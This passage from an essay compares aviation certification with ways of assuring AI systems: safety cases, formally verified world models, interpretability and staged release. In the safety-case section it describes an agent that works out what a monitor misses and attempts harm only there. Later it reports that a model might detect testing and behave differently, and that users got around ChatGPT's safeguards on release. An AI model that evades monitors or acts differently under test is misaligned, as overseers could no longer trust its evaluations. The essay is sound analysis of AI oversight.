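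RoboColiseum, a simulated test, offers a fairer comparison because it put four general models through the same tasks with the same control software. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at complex manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until someone told it to use the handles. The test used GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised models may have lost their lead since then. By late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two language models above every dedicated robot model in its index.

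These percentages aren't comparable with aviation targets. A 4% failure rate is 40,000 times the one in a million that EASA allows for landing short of the box, but a failure such as a misplaced bracket seldom hurts anyone. A success rate also doesn't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones, since a robot fails the task whether it stops before reaching the kettle or pours boiling water on somebody.

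Speed also limits what a general-purpose model can control. In one set of RoboColiseum trials, a task took an average of 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions, or about two minutes for each decision and the movements that followed. At double speed, the pitch-hold loop worked through earlier became unstable with 0.17 seconds of extra delay. A model this slow could not replace the control law in that loop, however good its decisions were. It would have to give instructions to a faster conventional controller, much as the X-62A's agents did. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly and did better when supervising an already trained controller. A success rate therefore measures the model and its controller together.

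The rates are rising fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's 41% on the two-armed robot was double its predecessor's result two months earlier. In Playground's index, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But nine of the ten leading systems in that index were less than three months old, too new to have a long record of use. Better performance also makes people more willing to hand over tasks that nobody has defined, and it doesn't supply the missing definition.

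### Arguing the case

One proposed substitute for the missing conditions is a safety case, like the one Waymo uses. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to make a positive case for its safety, with quantified guarantees. They consider red-teaming insufficient because testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour may miss some of it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe or, if it is able, that outside controls would stop it or that there is good reason to trust it not to try. For very advanced systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

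Inability is the easiest of these to show because it doesn't require explaining how the model works internally. If a model can't break into a test network even with expert help, it probably can't break into a better-defended one. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it is already wrong if the testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities.

Arguments from control resemble the case for the X-62A's run-time monitors. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's attempts, one task in a million ends in unprevented harm. Engineers can often defend an assumption like this for a part such as a fuel pump, because its failures don't depend on what the monitor would miss. An agent that could work out what the monitor misses might attempt harm only in those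 cases, and the rate of unprevented harm would go back to one task in 10,000.

Developers have begun to publish such arguments. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that its deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning.

A safety case requires the developer to state which model, uses and safeguards the claim covers. This can turn an open-ended deployment into something closer to a bounded task, but it does not by itself restore any of the three conditions. Reviewers can check each step of the argument, but the argument will have no step for a hazard that nobody thought of. Boeing's assessment of MCAS was also a structured argument, and it did not cover the case of a pilot who only partly reversed each movement.

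### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues would replace much of this argument with mathematics. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

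The proposal allows the AI to stay opaque, so it gives up an analyzable control law and relies entirely on the other two conditions, a bounded task and a known environment, much as run-time monitors do. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as a case where engineers have built adequate world models by hand, because the environment is known or controllable. They doubt that anyone could build one by hand for a system that deals directly with human users or the world economy.

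They also give a simple calculation of how errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the error probability is one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over a 1,000-step task is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an error probability of about one in a million per step. The real probability of safety could be much higher, since many errors do no harm, but the proof would not establish that.

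People are the hardest part of the environment to model. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable system needs a tractable theory of its whole performance, covering the physical, social and mental worlds. It also argues that developers must build the world model from symbolic rules and ordinary software instead of neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, instead of predicting what a person will do, the world model can list everything the person might do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case.

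For MCAS, a world model in which pilots might reverse only part of each nose-down movement would have exposed the danger. But if the model allows the pilot of an ordinary aircraft to do anything, including dive into the ground, no design passes. Someone has to decide which human behaviour is realistic, and Boeing got that judgement wrong.

Critics have focused on this dependence. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since a developer must show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend that effort on identifying threats directly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is extremely sceptical that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at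 least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers testing, but it doesn't help a regulator who has a valid proof and no way to judge its premises.

A developer could train the world model on data, but the model would then need its own safety evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction is not enough for safety, because errors in observation, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision of learned world models that a computer could also analyse formally.

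The main public attempt to build the tools has shifted its ambitions from controlling AI towards verifying other things. The UK research agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for the work because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

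One of Dalrymple's examples is a firewall with a proof that it works. A firewall has defined inputs, a specification that engineers can write down, and an environment made largely of other software. If a general model writes the firewall, the proof covers the firewall but not the model. Aviation has always worked this way with people, since the FAA does not need to understand an engineer's brain to approve the engineer's control law. AI can make such proofs much less work to produce, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that this will make verification practical for many more components. The same approach would work for the airline's agent if the airline wanted it to write a piece of software. But running the maintenance office means making a stream of decisions, and nobody has a specification for those.

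### Reading the neurons

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, so it is the only one of the three substitutes aimed at analyzability. Researchers had found neurons (units of the network, like the ReLUs in the drone networks) that seemed to have several unrelated functions. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. On this view, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

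In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of that old network were easy to interpret, but that between 99% and 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, but calls the overall claim a working hypothesis.

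Other studies offer some independent support. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a second Goodfire study, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. This suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any given moment. It is unknown whether the findings extend to leading companies' unpublished architectures.

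Other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% do not necessarily conflict, because knowing what a neuron responds to is different from knowing what the network will do. Engineers understood every part of the X-15's adaptive controller, but its behavior was still hard to predict. The developers of the fuel-gauge network, by contrast, could bound its output though they could not explain its weights. Certification would need something like that bound, and understanding individual neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing one.

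Interpretability findings could still be useful evidence. If a model approved a fraudulent invoice, investigators might find that its decision depended on the letterhead and not on the bank details, and engineers could then test other invoices with the same letterhead. After the Qantas upset, Airbus could go further and redesign an explicit algorithm to withstand every fault of that kind. No one has yet shown that interpretability can support a comparable claim about a large language model. Even if someone did, that would restore only the first condition, because a full account of how the agent plans maintenance would not establish which plan is right.

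### Approving a model or approving a job

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that a safety claim needs a defined operating domain. Risk assessment starts from a list of hazards, and a general model has so many possible uses that nobody can complete the list. On this view, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing its use, just as nobody can give a failure probability for an engine without knowing what aircraft it is on. The aviation record mostly supports Khlaaf. Even EASA's proposed rules for learned systems have the developer define the operating domain first.

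AI developers have tried to get round the lack of a fixed task by classifying the model instead. Aviation's assurance levels depend on what happens if a particular function fails, whereas Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, depend on what a model is capable of, such as giving substantial help to someone planning a catastrophe. This approach makes sense when the function is unknown. A developer can use it to decide how much protection a model needs, but not to show that the model will do any particular job well.

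Others would accept general models, but only in narrow deployments. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can attempt more than 200 tasks, but on the Mercedes-Benz lines it sorted brackets. The airline could similarly let its agent draft orders for listed parts, from listed suppliers, below a price limit. Ordinary software could check the part number, supplier and price, regardless of how the model produced the order. Such limits restore a bounded task and much of a known environment.

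Restricting the agent's outputs still leaves its inputs open, because it reads emails that anyone can write. The restrictions also remove most of the reason for buying a general model, and an airline that needs only routine orders might do better with a conventional program. People will be tempted to widen the job a little at a time. Garmin's Autoland operated outside its intended domain in its first real emergency, even though it has far fewer possible uses than a language model.

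A third view is that broad testing followed by staged release can be enough. Developers test a model, give outside assessors access, release it to a limited group and widen access if nothing serious goes wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, pre-release checks on the most capable models in 2024 relied on independent testing and red-teaming. Anthropic's safety levels are part of a voluntary commitment, whereas an aviation authority can refuse a certificate.

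The best argument for staged release is that it produces so much evidence. Three million test landings would have taken 164 years, but a model that answers 30 million requests a day reaches three million in under two and a half hours. If there were no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in a million. Engineers can also correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

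The calculation holds only if somebody recognises each failure. If reviewers notice only one harmful answer in ten, the same clean record supports a limit of one in 100,000. Reviewers may miss bad medical advice because it can look just like good advice, whereas a bad landing is obvious. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The tests would then not be a fair sample of its behaviour in service, however many were run.

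They also point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Supporters of staged release can cite the same episode, because real use quickly exposed what testing had missed and the damage was limited. Their argument holds for failures that do little harm the first time. An agent with authority over a power grid or a company's payments could do its worst damage the first time it fails, and starting with a small group of users would help only if the harm stayed within that group.
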